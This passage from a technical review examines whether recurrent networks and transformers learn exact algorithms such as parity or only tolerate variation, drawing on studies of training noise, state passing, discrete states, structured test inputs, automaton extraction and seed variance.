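A more basic obstacle to extending the theory to transformers is that they have no update rule that they apply after each symbol. In a recurrent network, a merger returns the computation to an earlier state, and the same update rule continues from there. Without such a rule, merged attention patterns don't produce an automaton in the same way. Van Rossem and Saxe cite earlier work in which transformers failed to generalize to parity strings of arbitrary length, and they leave open how mergers might help transformers.

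### How free of noise was the training?

The theory treats gradient descent as a smooth, continuous process without noise or regularization, so training is deterministic once the starting weights are fixed. In this account, states can therefore merge without noise. Van Rossem and Saxe add that noise and regularization "may also play a crucial role in generalization in some settings".

The parity experiment had one source of randomness during training. Each update used 128 of the 2,046 strings, so its direction differed somewhat from that of an update on the full training set. This noise fades as the network fits every string, because the error on each batch approaches zero. It could still have helped earlier in training, and the paper reports no parity run that used the full training set at every step.

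Anselmi's binary adders come closer to training without noise. For the training sets of 64 and 16 sums, each batch was the whole set, so there was no sampling noise. The networks Anselmi tested made no errors on any sum of numbers with up to 14 binary digits, on long random sequences, or on inputs chosen to be difficult. But Anselmi used an unusual loss function, which is zero when the network assigns the right answer a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 and penalizes both lower and higher confidence. The penalty on high confidence is a form of regularization. Training on only 16 sums also required a procedure that adjusted single weights, and the loss didn't reach zero until epoch 302,834.

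Two other studies suggest that random batches aren't essential. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that plain gradient descent can find solutions to modular arithmetic, though on inputs of fixed size. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* gives a theory in which gradient descent favours solutions that use only a few dimensions of the hidden state and therefore keep working on longer sequences. The theory covers linear networks, but the paper's experiments found the same tendency in some nonlinear ones. So a network can probably learn parity without noise in training, though a run on the full training set would test this more directly.

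### Can merged states absorb errors?

A network that learned without noise may still tolerate it. The replacement argument assumes that merged hidden states are identical, but in practice they are only close. Even in the theory, the distance between them shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. Applying the argument to 10,000 symbols takes at least about 1,000 string replacements, each of which ignores a small mismatch.

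The effect of these mismatches depends on the update rule. Suppose each one is 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. If every update shrinks differences by a tenth, the total error never exceeds 10% of the standard deviation, even with a new mismatch at every step. If updates leave differences unchanged, a thousand mismatches could add up to ten standard deviations in the worst case. If updates enlarge differences by a tenth, a single mismatch grows to a full standard deviation in about 50 steps.

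The correct answers at length 10,000 make it very unlikely that errors grow steadily. We would expect these answers if the updates shrink errors, but also if the updates preserve them and the actual mismatches are far smaller than 1%.

The redundant states show that the network removes at least some differences. For example, if the strings 0 and 11 have separate hidden states but 00000 and 110000 share one, then reading four more zeros has erased the difference. But a disturbance could push the hidden state in a direction in which the training strings never differed, and the updates might not correct it. A ReLU unit removes a small error when its input is well below zero, because its output stays at zero, but it passes the error on in full when its input is positive.

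One could test whether a network has trapping regions by adding a small disturbance to its hidden state, letting it read more symbols, and measuring whether the state returns to the path it would otherwise have taken. Oliva and Lago-Fernández did this with networks they had trained with noise. None of Van Rossem and Saxe's nine sets of supplementary results involves disturbing a hidden state, so it is unknown whether their parity networks have trapping regions or would lose track of the parity after a few small errors.

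## Does training on noisy or varied internal states extend the length a network can handle?

Training on varied internal states can extend the length a network handles, but the kind of state matters more than the noise. The best evidence comes from Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. They gave recurrent language models different starting states during training, then measured how well the models predicted long texts. Pure noise helped little. When the starting states were ones the models had reached on other texts, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) kept working on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

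### Why long texts lead to unfamiliar states

Most of the experiments used Mamba-2, a recurrent architecture with affine updates. The main measure was perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A model passes Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's test of length generalization if its perplexity never gets worse after the position where it predicts best within the training range.

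The original models fail this test, and their hidden states also change as the text goes on. In a model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the state is almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, where the training texts ended. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore propose the "unexplored states hypothesis", that recurrent models fail on long inputs because training covered only some of the states that long inputs produce.

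Two other results fit this hypothesis. Models trained on longer texts generalized better, and more training on short texts made generalization worse. An 85m-parameter model trained on texts of 1,024 tokens began to fail only after it had seen at least 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule of thumb recommends for its size. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks, by contrast, solved long strings only late in training, when their states merged. So extra training on short inputs can help or hurt.

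### Four starting states

A recurrent model normally starts each text with a hidden state of zeros. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training with four alternatives, each closer to the states that a long text produces.

With random noise, every number in the starting state is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a fixed variance.

With fitted noise, the numbers are still independent, but their mean and variance match those of the final states that the model reaches in training. The fit is separate for each "head", a part of one layer's state. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a head's state has 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, which all share one mean and one variance.

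State passing starts a text from the final state of an unrelated text. One time in ten it uses zeros instead, so the model still learns to handle texts with nothing before them.

The last method, truncated backpropagation through time, splits a long text into chunks and starts each chunk from the final state of the one before. The training signal doesn't cross the boundaries between chunks.

The altered starting states appear only in training, and every test starts from zeros. After 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training, the results on texts of up to 32,000 tokens were:

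| Starting state in training | 370m | 780m | 1.3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slightly better | fails | fails |
| Fitted noise | much better | much better | fails |
| Final state of another text | works | works | works |
| State carried over between chunks | works | works | works |

Extra training can't explain the successes, because the models with random noise were trained for the same 100 extra steps. The scale of the noise might explain some of the failures. In a smaller 125M model, random noise worked at the right scale, while too much hurt performance and too little had no effect. But the scale of fitted noise comes from the fit, and fitted noise still failed on the 1.3B model.

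Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that the numbers in a larger model's state depend on each other in ways that independent noise doesn't reproduce. In a simple hypothetical case, two numbers in the state are always equal, either both 1 or both −1. Noise fitted to each number separately would have the right mean (0) and variance (1), but the two numbers would have opposite signs half the time. With ten such pairs, only one noisy state in 1,024 would have matching signs in every pair, so the model would train almost entirely on states that never occur in use.

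These results support a narrow version of the robustness explanation, in which training with noise helps a network handle longer inputs to the extent that the noise disturbs its state in the same way long inputs do. They count against the simplest version, in which any training that makes a network tolerate disturbed states also makes it work on longer inputs.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that training on long sequences isn't always necessary. This holds for the length of the training texts, but less clearly for the states the model trains on. State passing starts a text from the final state of an earlier one, which already contains traces of the state that text started from. With a reset one time in ten, a starting state has on average passed through about nine earlier texts, or some 18,000 tokens. The model has therefore trained on the states of a long input, although that input was a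 string of unrelated texts.

### Would the same training work for parity?

Training from the right starting states could help, as the fading network from earlier shows. It loses 1% of its stored parity at each step but makes no mistakes on strings of up to 10 symbols. If each string of 10 started from the state the previous one left behind, the stored value would fall below the read-out's limit within 24 strings. The network would then make errors, which training could remove by raising the weight.

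State passing wouldn't work for parity without a change to the labels. In a language model, the right next token doesn't depend on unrelated text that came before, so the model can learn to disregard the state left over from that text. A parity network that starts in the state "odd" and reads a 1 should output "even". If the label covers only the new string, it is "odd", and training would teach the network to discard the parity it needs to keep. Carrying the state over between chunks of one string avoids this problem but requires correct labels for a long string, so success at that length would no longer be length generalization in the strict sense.

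Even with the right labels, training on more states does not guarantee that a network will handle lengths beyond those covered. The step counter that fails at T + 1 may still fail, but at a larger T. A guarantee requires that longer inputs stop producing new kinds of states, as happens in a network with trapping regions. State passing moves models in this direction, since the spread of the 130m model's states no longer changed much after token 2,048. But a stable spread is a statistical property, much weaker than a proof that every update leads to the correct next region.

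### What the models can do with 128,000 tokens

With 500 steps of state passing, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token texts kept their perplexity steady up to 128,000 tokens.

A model can keep its perplexity steady as sequences get longer without learning an algorithm or even having a long memory. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out that a model that used only the last 2,000 or so tokens would do about equally well at any length. Parity, however, depends on the first symbol as much as the last.

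They also measured how much distant tokens affect a model's predictions by comparing its prediction from the full text with its prediction from only the recent part, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The original 1.3b model depended heavily on the first tokens of a text of 8,192, and state passing greatly reduced this dependence. That is an improvement for ordinary text, but on random parity strings a correct network would score 0.5 wherever the string was cut, because the missing part contains an odd number of ones half the time.

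Errors in a language model's state can fade as information about distant tokens does. *STEPQuant* (2026), a study of how to store recurrent states with fewer bits, injected a single rounding error into the state. Between 129 and 1,024 steps later, the error's average effect on what the model read from the state was below 5% of the initial effect. This isn't evidence that the model corrected the error, because in affine models like Mamba the stored information can decay along with it. A model that recovers from one error may also still do worse when errors are added at every step. When the state of a 27-billion-parameter model was stored with ordinary 6-bit rounding at every step, its excess loss rose from about 2.0 between 24,000 and 32,000 tokens to 3.9 between 56,000 and 63,000.

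The retrained models can, however, recall information from further back than their training length. In one task, a model must find a five-digit number hidden in filler text and repeat it at the end. After fine-tuning with fitted noise on texts of 2,048 tokens, the 780m model did this perfectly on texts of 256,000 tokens. Models fine-tuned without noise handled texts at most half as long as the noise-trained models did. This is probably the best result for noise in the study. State passing also improved scores on BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through long texts.

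Copying is more demanding because every symbol matters. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained 45m-parameter models from scratch to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens, then tested them on sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%. If errors were independent, a model with 47% accuracy would copy a whole sequence of 300 correctly about once in 10⁹⁸ attempts. Despite the improvement, a model that gets more than half the characters wrong isn't carrying out an exact copying procedure at that length. No model with a state of fixed size and finite precision could copy sequences of every length, because its state can hold only a limited amount of information.

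### Noise at every step

These experiments add noise only once, at the start of a text. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, instead added Gaussian noise to every recurrent unit at every step. Their networks learned which of two actions a cue predicted, though each cue was right only some of the time. Each training trial showed the same cue five times. The test trials mixed cues, so the best strategy was to add up the evidence and give more weight to the more reliable cues.

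Networks trained without noise had learned the cues well, but on mixed trials they relied on the first cue alone. Networks trained with noise used all the cues and chose the better action 87.3% of the time, close to the best possible 91.9%. Dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training, reached 84.7%. The networks trained with noise also used the later cues in sequences of 10 and 15 cues, although the training sequences had only five.

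This is good evidence that state noise can produce a general strategy that the training task didn't require. But the strategy may not reflect robustness, because a robust network should do at least as well when the noise stops, and these networks did much worse. Their responses fluctuated about 3.6 times as much for the least reliable cues as for the most reliable, while the average response strength barely differed. The noise had become part of how the networks represented reliability. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) likewise concludes that training noise can become an integral part of what a recurrent network computes.

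Weighing evidence is also more forgiving than parity. As with majority, the answer usually stays the same if the network misjudges one cue out of fifteen. By Maass and Sontag's theorem, a network with Gaussian noise at every step can't compute parity reliably on long strings. Training with such noise could still help a parity network, but the network would have to run with little or no noise on long strings.

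### Removing noise from the state

Another approach is to remove noise from the hidden state at every step. In 1993, Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, noted that recurrent networks often drift from one state to another, especially on strings longer than those in training. They treated each hidden state h as one of a finite set of true states c₁, c₂, … plus Gaussian noise caused by imperfect weights. Their network estimates how probable each true state is, given h, and replaces h with the average

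h̄ = Σ cᵢ · P(cᵢ | h).

For parity, let the true states be 1 and −1, equally common, with noise of variance σ². The average then works out as

h̄ = tanh(h/σ²).

With σ² = ½, this is the tanh(2s) step of the one-unit parity network from earlier. The tanh that gave that network its trapping regions therefore also computes the best guess at a noisy stored bit. In Das and Mozer's method, σ² shrinks as the training error falls. At σ² = 0.1, the weight becomes 10, and the network can tolerate disturbances almost three times as large as at σ² = ½.

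Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, used a stricter method that forces the state to isolated points during training. This makes the state jump suddenly, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead. Das and Mozer compared their gradual method with a rigid one of this kind, with clustering after training, and with no clustering. They trained on 50 to 150 strings of at most 5 to 10 symbols from each of seven regular languages. On 3,000 new strings per language, the gradual method made the fewest errors, though they don't report errors separately for longer strings.

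As with the capped counter that rounds its total, clean states don't guarantee the right transitions between them.

### Recent networks with discrete states

In several recent studies, a transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, which makes it recurrent in depth. Without any clean-up, this extends the range of lengths it can handle but doesn't remove the limit. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained such models to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. Their larger model got every ball right in 99.4% of tests with 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% with 20 to 40, but was near chance with 40 to 80. An ordinary 12-layer transformer scored 38.1% with 11 to 19 swaps and zero with 20 to 40.

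*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found a likely reason in similar models that follow chains of links between items. The internal states gradually degrade, and the models correct few of their errors, so a mistake persists and leads to others. In one model, the probability of the right intermediate item peaked at about 0.95 to 1.00 for steps within the training range, but at 0.90 to 0.92 for the next two steps.

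In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much clean-up helps. The task was to compute every value in a network of sums, differences and products modulo 23, where some values depend on others. They trained on problems with up to 32 values and tested on up to 128, counting a problem as solved only if every value was right. Each pass through the model computes the values that depend only on those already known.

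A model with continuous states gradually got worse as problems got larger, even when its values were supervised at every pass during training. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to accumulating noise. A second version, which converted the state after each pass into discrete symbols, such as a value from 0 to 22, and then back into a vector, did considerably better. A third version also replaced some of the values with wrong ones during training, so that the model learned to correct them on the next pass. It was nearly perfect at every size tested.

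The wrong values are a kind of state noise, and here the noise clearly helped. It was also realistic, since the model's own mistakes are wrong values from 0 to 22. But the model can repair a mistake only if it still has access to the problem and can compute the value again. A recurrent parity network can't do this, because it no longer has the earlier symbols. Snapping its state to the nearest of two points removes small errors, but if the state flips from "even" to "odd" by mistake, the network can't detect the error, because "odd" is also a valid state.

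Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, went further and built networks with only finitely many possible states at each point of a graph, handling quantities such as distances separately so that rounding couldn't damage them. After training on graphs with at most 16 points, the networks made no errors on standard tasks such as finding shortest paths, in tests that included graphs with up to 1,600 points. Because the states are discrete, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also prove that the learned procedures are correct on any input.

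Neither study shows that clean states lead a network to discover an algorithm, because the training data already contained the steps. Altabaa and colleagues supervised the intermediate values, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supervised each change of state. In contrast, van Rossem and Saxe trained their parity networks only on the correct answers.

Papazov and colleagues gave their networks somewhat less help, because the training data showed what an expert program read, wrote and did next on a grid of symbols but hid the program's internal states. From 25 examples of binary addition with at most three digits, small networks learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The basic version updates its hidden state linearly and does nothing to remove errors from it. Writing to the grid removes some errors, because the network always writes the symbol with the highest score, which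 discards small errors in the scores. Errors in the hidden state can still carry over from one step to the next, which is probably why the proofs for the networks themselves need assumptions about stability.

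## Which tests of a network's outputs can tell the two apart?

The simplest test of the two explanations is to give a trained network new strings and check its answers. A network that has learned the algorithm is right on every string, so a single repeatable error rules out that explanation. A network that only tolerates variation should be right on strings that affect it much as its training strings did, but may be wrong on others. The most useful test strings therefore differ from the training strings in some specific way.

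### Accuracy at increasing lengths

The usual test plots accuracy against length, though any of the resulting curve shapes can mislead. The curve stays flat at 100% if the network has learned the algorithm, but should hold for a while and then fall if the network is only robust to training noise. The fall is gradual if errors are random and occasional, and sudden if an error builds up on every string until it exceeds the margin.

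Accuracy that stays flat as sequences get longer may still fall at lengths beyond those tested. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained tiny recurrent networks on sequences of 2 to 50 opening and closing brackets. After each bracket, the network had to report whether every bracket so far had been closed, which requires counting the open ones. A sequence counted as correct only if all these answers were right. On sequences of 52 to 100 brackets, ten LSTMs averaged almost exactly 100%, and the worst scored 99.8%. On 100 sequences of 1,000 brackets each, all ten scored 0%. Of the 20 networks of other types, one got 4% of these longer sequences right and the rest got none.

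The LSTMs' failure between length 100 and length 1,000 looks sudden, though its cause was probably gradual. On average, they made their first error at about symbol 917. El-Naggar and colleagues also tried 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, and most LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their count reached zero too early. Losing a tiny fraction of the count at each step is enough to cause this. Suppose a network keeps 99.99% of its count at each step, adds 1 for an opening bracket, subtracts 1 for a closing one, and outputs "all closed" when the count is below 0.5. After 25 opening and 25 closing brackets, the count is off by only 0.06. With 500 opening brackets followed by closing ones, the network outputs "all closed" while 24 brackets are still open. The network counts, but inexactly, and the position of its first error is more informative than its accuracy at any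 one length.

These results come from very small networks trained with the standard methods of the time, and they don't set a limit on what recurrent networks can learn. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) had already reported that, of 20 networks trained on counts of 1 to 10, two still worked at 100,000, the highest count tested. The best of the other 18 reached 433.

Accuracy can decline gradually with length even if the individual steps get no harder. If a network gets each digit of a sum right 99.9% of the time, independently, then 90% of its 100-digit answers are entirely right but only 37% of its 1,000-digit answers are. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) describes something similar in transformers that learned addition from numbers of up to 40 digits. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the errors at 100 digits involved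 only a single digit. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so they don't seem to come from a failure to learn carrying.

The same study found that the lengths a network can handle may depend heavily on the lengths it was trained on. Networks trained on up to 10 digits didn't work beyond 10, those trained on up to 20 worked up to 25, and those trained on up to 30 worked up to 45. The best networks trained on up to 40 digits were nearly perfect at 100, the longest length tested. An exact algorithm would work at any length, so these limits are evidence that the networks with shorter training didn't learn one. They are also a reason to doubt that the flat curve up to 100 continues forever.

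Sudden breaks in accuracy are hard to interpret without more information. One transformer variant in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) scored at least 98.8% at five successive lengths, then 48.6% and 0% at the next two. Such a break could come from a stored count that reaches its cap, or from a code for positions that training never covered. Averaging across networks can also hide breaks. If ten networks each fail suddenly at a different length, their average accuracy declines gradually.

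### Inputs with unusual structure

A long input can still be easy. The Neural GPU applies the same few layers as many times as the input has symbols. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) reported that it multiplied binary numbers perfectly at every length its developers could test, up to about 2,000 digits. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained Neural GPUs on 20-digit numbers and found that the networks got more than 99% of random 100-digit sums completely right.

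Price and colleagues then tried sums with long carries, such as 01111111 + 00000001 in binary, where a carry runs from the right-hand end through almost the whole number. A network that has learned addition handles long carries as easily as short ones, but one that has only learned to handle carries of the usual lengths should fail on longer ones. The Neural GPUs typically failed once a carry ran for more than about 20 binary digits, or about 6 decimal digits.

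Random tests almost never include such a carry. For a carry to start at the first of 20 binary positions, both digits there must be 1, which has a probability of ¼. For it to run through the next position, exactly one of the two digits there must be 1, which has a probability of ½. (With two 1s, a new carry would start whatever came before.) The probability that it runs through all 19 remaining positions is therefore

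¼ × (½)^19 = 2^(−21),

or about 1 in 2 million. A sum of two 100-digit binary numbers has 81 places where a carry of this length could start, but the chance that it contains one is still only about 1 in 26,000. A test on 1,000 random sums would probably miss the problem entirely.

Adding long carries to the training data extended the networks' range but didn't teach them the general rule. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could run for more than 20, and the networks usually learned to handle carries of 20 digits but not of 30.

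A network that correctly multiplied 2 by 2 got the wrong answer when each 2 had 99 leading zeros. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits padded this way. Different networks failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks could remove these errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

Test sequences with an unusual structure can expose a shortcut even at lengths the network has trained on. A shortcut is a computation that gives the right answers on training-like inputs without carrying out the general procedure. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) trained Mamba-2 models on sequences of up to 50 instructions that write a bit, read the current bit, do nothing, or undo the last write. The two-layer model got 98.55% of ordinary test sequences right. Zhou then built sequences of at most 50 instructions with eleven writes in a row followed by ten undos,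 so that the right answer was the first bit written. Accuracy fell to 41.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhou's explanation is that the model often flips the current bit instead of retrieving the earlier one, which works whenever the two bits differ. This is probably incomplete. If the written bits are random, ten flips cancel out and leave the last bit written, which matches the first bit half the time, so a model that only flipped bits would score 50%. Whatever the model does, it hasn't learned the general rule, and the failure can't be due to length.

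Structured tests cover only the patterns their designers think of, so a network that handles long carries may still fail on an untested pattern.

### Long gaps between a symbol and its use

Another way to find rare failures is to make rare strings more common in the tests. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) does this with a task that requires remembering a single bit. Each string consists of instructions paired with bits. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network must produce the bit most recently stored. A finite automaton can do this with one state for each value of the bit.

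The training and test strings all had 512 symbols, or 256 pairs, but differed in their mix of instructions. In training, 80% were "ignore", and the rest were split equally between "write" and "read". The "sparse" test had 98% "ignore", which creates long gaps between a write and the read that needs it. The "dense" test had only 10% "ignore", so the network had to pick out the latest of many writes. The chance that 100 successive instructions include no write is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, in the training mix and 37% in the sparse test.

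A network with the right automaton would make no errors on either test, since neither the gap nor the number of earlier writes affects its rule. A network that tolerates only the variation in its training data could fail both. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, and all but a few that hadn't finished learning the task were perfect on 26,508 reads from the training mix. On about 350,000 reads from each of the other two mixes, nearly all the networks made errors. The error rates varied greatly between runs, and even between points in the same run.

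In contrast, a small LSTM made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs, after training on a twentieth as many strings. This is strong evidence that the LSTM's rule doesn't depend on the mix of instructions. It is weaker evidence about length, and Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks might still fail over extremely long gaps. Not every recurrent model does as well. Zhou also trained Mamba-2 on the ordinary task, without undos, and its accuracy on sequences up to twice the training length was 96.25% with one layer and 99.05% with two.

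Liu and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the transformers' errors. Randomly switching off half of the numbers that represent each input symbol during training cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Pushing the network to concentrate its attention on fewer positions cut errors about tenfold, but some networks then concentrated on the wrong position. Larger networks and more training helped less, and changes that reduced errors on sparse strings often increased them on dense ones. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best. After that, 6 of 25 networks made no errors in the tests, but those strings no longer tested anything beyond the training distribution.

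Later designs have done much better. *TRA* (2025) introduced a transformer that discards irrelevant positions and measures distance only among those that remain, which makes the latest write easy to find. The table gives the percentage of strings that it and four other transformers answered without any error, averaged over four training runs:

| Transformer | Training mix | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
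| No position code | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Rotary position code | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Contextual position code | 100 | 100 | 95.1 |
| TRA | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The transformer without a position code failed on almost every dense string, so someone who tested it only on sparse strings would wrongly conclude that it had nearly solved the task.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) describes a method that lets the symbols between two positions change how strongly one attends to the other. It reports that a one-layer network using this method had an error rate of 0.0001% on sparse strings, compared with 40.3% for a network of the same size using a rotary code. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, ALiBi, a code that favours recent positions, nearly solved both tests. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that this bias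 could help because ordinary attention at a fixed precision can't reliably locate the latest of several writes.

Even a perfect score on all three mixes leaves other patterns untested. In a harder task from *TRA*, the network must output the symbol just before or after the first or last appearance of a trigger symbol. The networks trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and were tested on inputs of 51 to 500. The Forgetting Transformer, which had come close to solving the original task, scored between 52% and 76% depending on the instruction, while TRA scored between 96% and 100%.

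### Searching for a counterexample

One can search for strings that the network might misclassify instead of guessing them. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) adapts L*, a classical algorithm that infers an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the automaton accepts a given string, which one can answer by classifying the string with the trained network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, which string proves it wrong. One can't answer this second query by running the network on every string.

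Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately. They divide the network's hidden states into cells, treat each cell as a state of a second automaton, and explore this automaton and the proposed one side by side. If the two conflict, at least one of them does not match the network, and running the network on a few strings shows which.

In one round of this for the capped counter, whose total stops at 10, the proposed automaton could be the two-state one for parity. Suppose the hidden states are so far divided into a cell for a total of 0 and a cell for all larger totals. The strings 1 and 11 both lead to the cell for larger totals but to different states of the parity automaton, so the partition and the automaton conflict. We don't need to find a continuation that separates the two automaton states, because the automaton already outputs "odd" for 1 and "even" for 11. We then run the network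 on both strings. If its output differed from the automaton's on either, that string would be a counterexample. The outputs match on both, so the cells are too coarse, and we split the cell for larger totals to separate a total of 1 from a total of 2.

After eight more such rounds, every total has its own cell. Ten ones and eleven ones still lead to the same cell, and this time the network gives the wrong answer for eleven ones, so the search has found a counterexample. The search uses hidden states as a guide, but anyone can confirm the counterexample from the network's output.

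If a network has learned the task's automaton, this search should return that automaton and find no errors. It did so in under two seconds for each of the networks trained on seven simple regular languages. Other networks did just as well in ordinary tests, but the search found errors in them. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses was perfect on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet within seconds the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such error, which is unsurprising because a random string of the 38 permitted characters ends in ".net" about once in 2 million tries.

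This test is especially good at distinguishing tolerance of long inputs from having learned the rule, because the counterexamples can be very short. But a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that the network is correct. Weiss and colleagues point out that the network can still differ from both automata where the two agree. In one of their experiments, the search accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The search also often ran out of time on networks with complicated behaviour.

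### How many strings, and how many networks?

Small tests allow surprisingly high error rates. Suppose a network errs on a proportion p of the strings in some distribution. The chance that it makes no errors on n independent strings is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 30, the limit is 9.5%, so a network with a perfect score on 30 strings could still be wrong on almost one string in ten. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, we need about 3,000 strings. Each LSTM in the flip-flop study made no errors on about 350,000 reads per test, which would put the limit near 1 in 100,000 if the reads were independent. But reads from the same string aren't fully independent, because several can depend on the same write.

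The limit also applies only to the distribution the test strings were drawn from. A Neural GPU could get a million random 20-digit binary sums right and still fail on every sum with a carry that runs through all 20 digits, because a sample of that size has a 62% chance of containing no such sum.

The other source of chance is training itself. Networks with the same design and data can differ widely because they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed. Price and colleagues trained a Neural GPU on decimal addition with 1,121 seeds and recorded how long a carry had to be before each network was wrong more than half the time. That length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 digits for 5.5%. The best network reached 112 digits. If 5.5% of seeds succeed, a study with five seeds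 has a 75% chance of seeing no success at all. A study that reports only its best seed can make a rare success look typical.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same split in transformers. They trained transformers from hundreds of random seeds on addition with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit addition. At many network sizes, the results fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, with few in between. Few networks then score near the average. For example, if 40% of networks score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average of 40% suggests a partial skill that none of them has. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the share of networks that succeed separately from how well the successful ones do.

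In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, ten networks were all perfect within the training range but differed greatly at 100 digits. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) also found large differences between five seeds with identical training data. Researchers therefore need to test whether each trained network has learned an algorithm, and can't draw a conclusion about the architecture from one successful seed. They should report the results for every seed and set the criterion for success in advance. Liu (2026) set one in advance in *First Passage Attention*, where the new design met the criterion on 11 to 13 of 15 seeds in one set of tests and several standard transformers met it on none. Researchers who pick the best seed should test it again on new strings, because it may have scored highest partly by luck.

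A single confirmed error refutes the claim that a network has learned a fully general algorithm. The network may still be carrying out an exact but wrong procedure, so the error doesn't prove that it merely tolerates noise. No finite set of correct answers can prove that a network has learned a fully general algorithm, as the earlier step counter example showed.

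## Which tests of a network's internal workings can tell the two apart?

Tests of a network's outputs can prove that it hasn't learned parity, but not that it has, because nobody can run it on every string. Internal tests can go further by examining single updates. If the network has learned the algorithm, its hidden states fall into classes, and each symbol takes every state in one class to the correct next class. Parity needs two classes, even and odd, and has two symbols, so there are four transitions to check. It is hard, however, to find the classes and check every hidden state in them.

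The four networks below all answer correctly on every string of up to 10 symbols, but they store parity in different ways. In the last three, s starts at 1 and its sign stores the parity.

| Network | How it works | Correct at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Each string of up to 10 symbols has its own hidden state, and an eleventh symbol leads to the state of a one-symbol string with the wrong parity | No, it fails at length 11 |
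| Leaking memory | s' = 0.99(1 − 2x)s | No, it fails at length 230 |
| Noise-correcting memory | s' = tanh(2(1 − 2x)s) | Yes |
| Exact memory | s' = (1 − 2x)s | Yes, but it never removes an error |

### Extracting an automaton

One test turns the network's hidden states into an automaton and compares it with the task's automaton. Researchers have done this since 1991, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which uses the same idea to build automata that translate one string into another. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the approach assumes hidden states with similar meanings lie close together.

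Van Rossem and Saxe extracted their parity automaton by merging nearby hidden states and recording the transitions between them. They then removed redundant states with Hopcroft's algorithm, which groups states by their answers and repeatedly splits the groups, much as in the earlier proof about short test strings. The smallest equivalent automaton is unique, so a network passes if this automaton has two states and the transitions of parity.

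Extraction can reveal errors on strings longer than those we run. The capped counter is right on every string of up to 10 symbols. But when we feed a 1 to its hidden state for a total of 10, the total stays at 10, whereas every other even total becomes odd. Hopcroft's algorithm therefore separates 10 from the other even totals, then 9 from the other odd totals, and so on, until all 11 states are separate. The tree also fails, because it has 21 states after minimization.

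The leaking memory can pass, however. After strings of up to 10 symbols, the size of s lies between 0.904 and 1. Suppose we treat values within 0.02 of each other as one state. Then 1 merges with 0.99, 0.99 with 0.98, and so on down to 0.904, so all the positive values form one state and all the negative values another. This is exactly the parity automaton, although the network fails at length 230.

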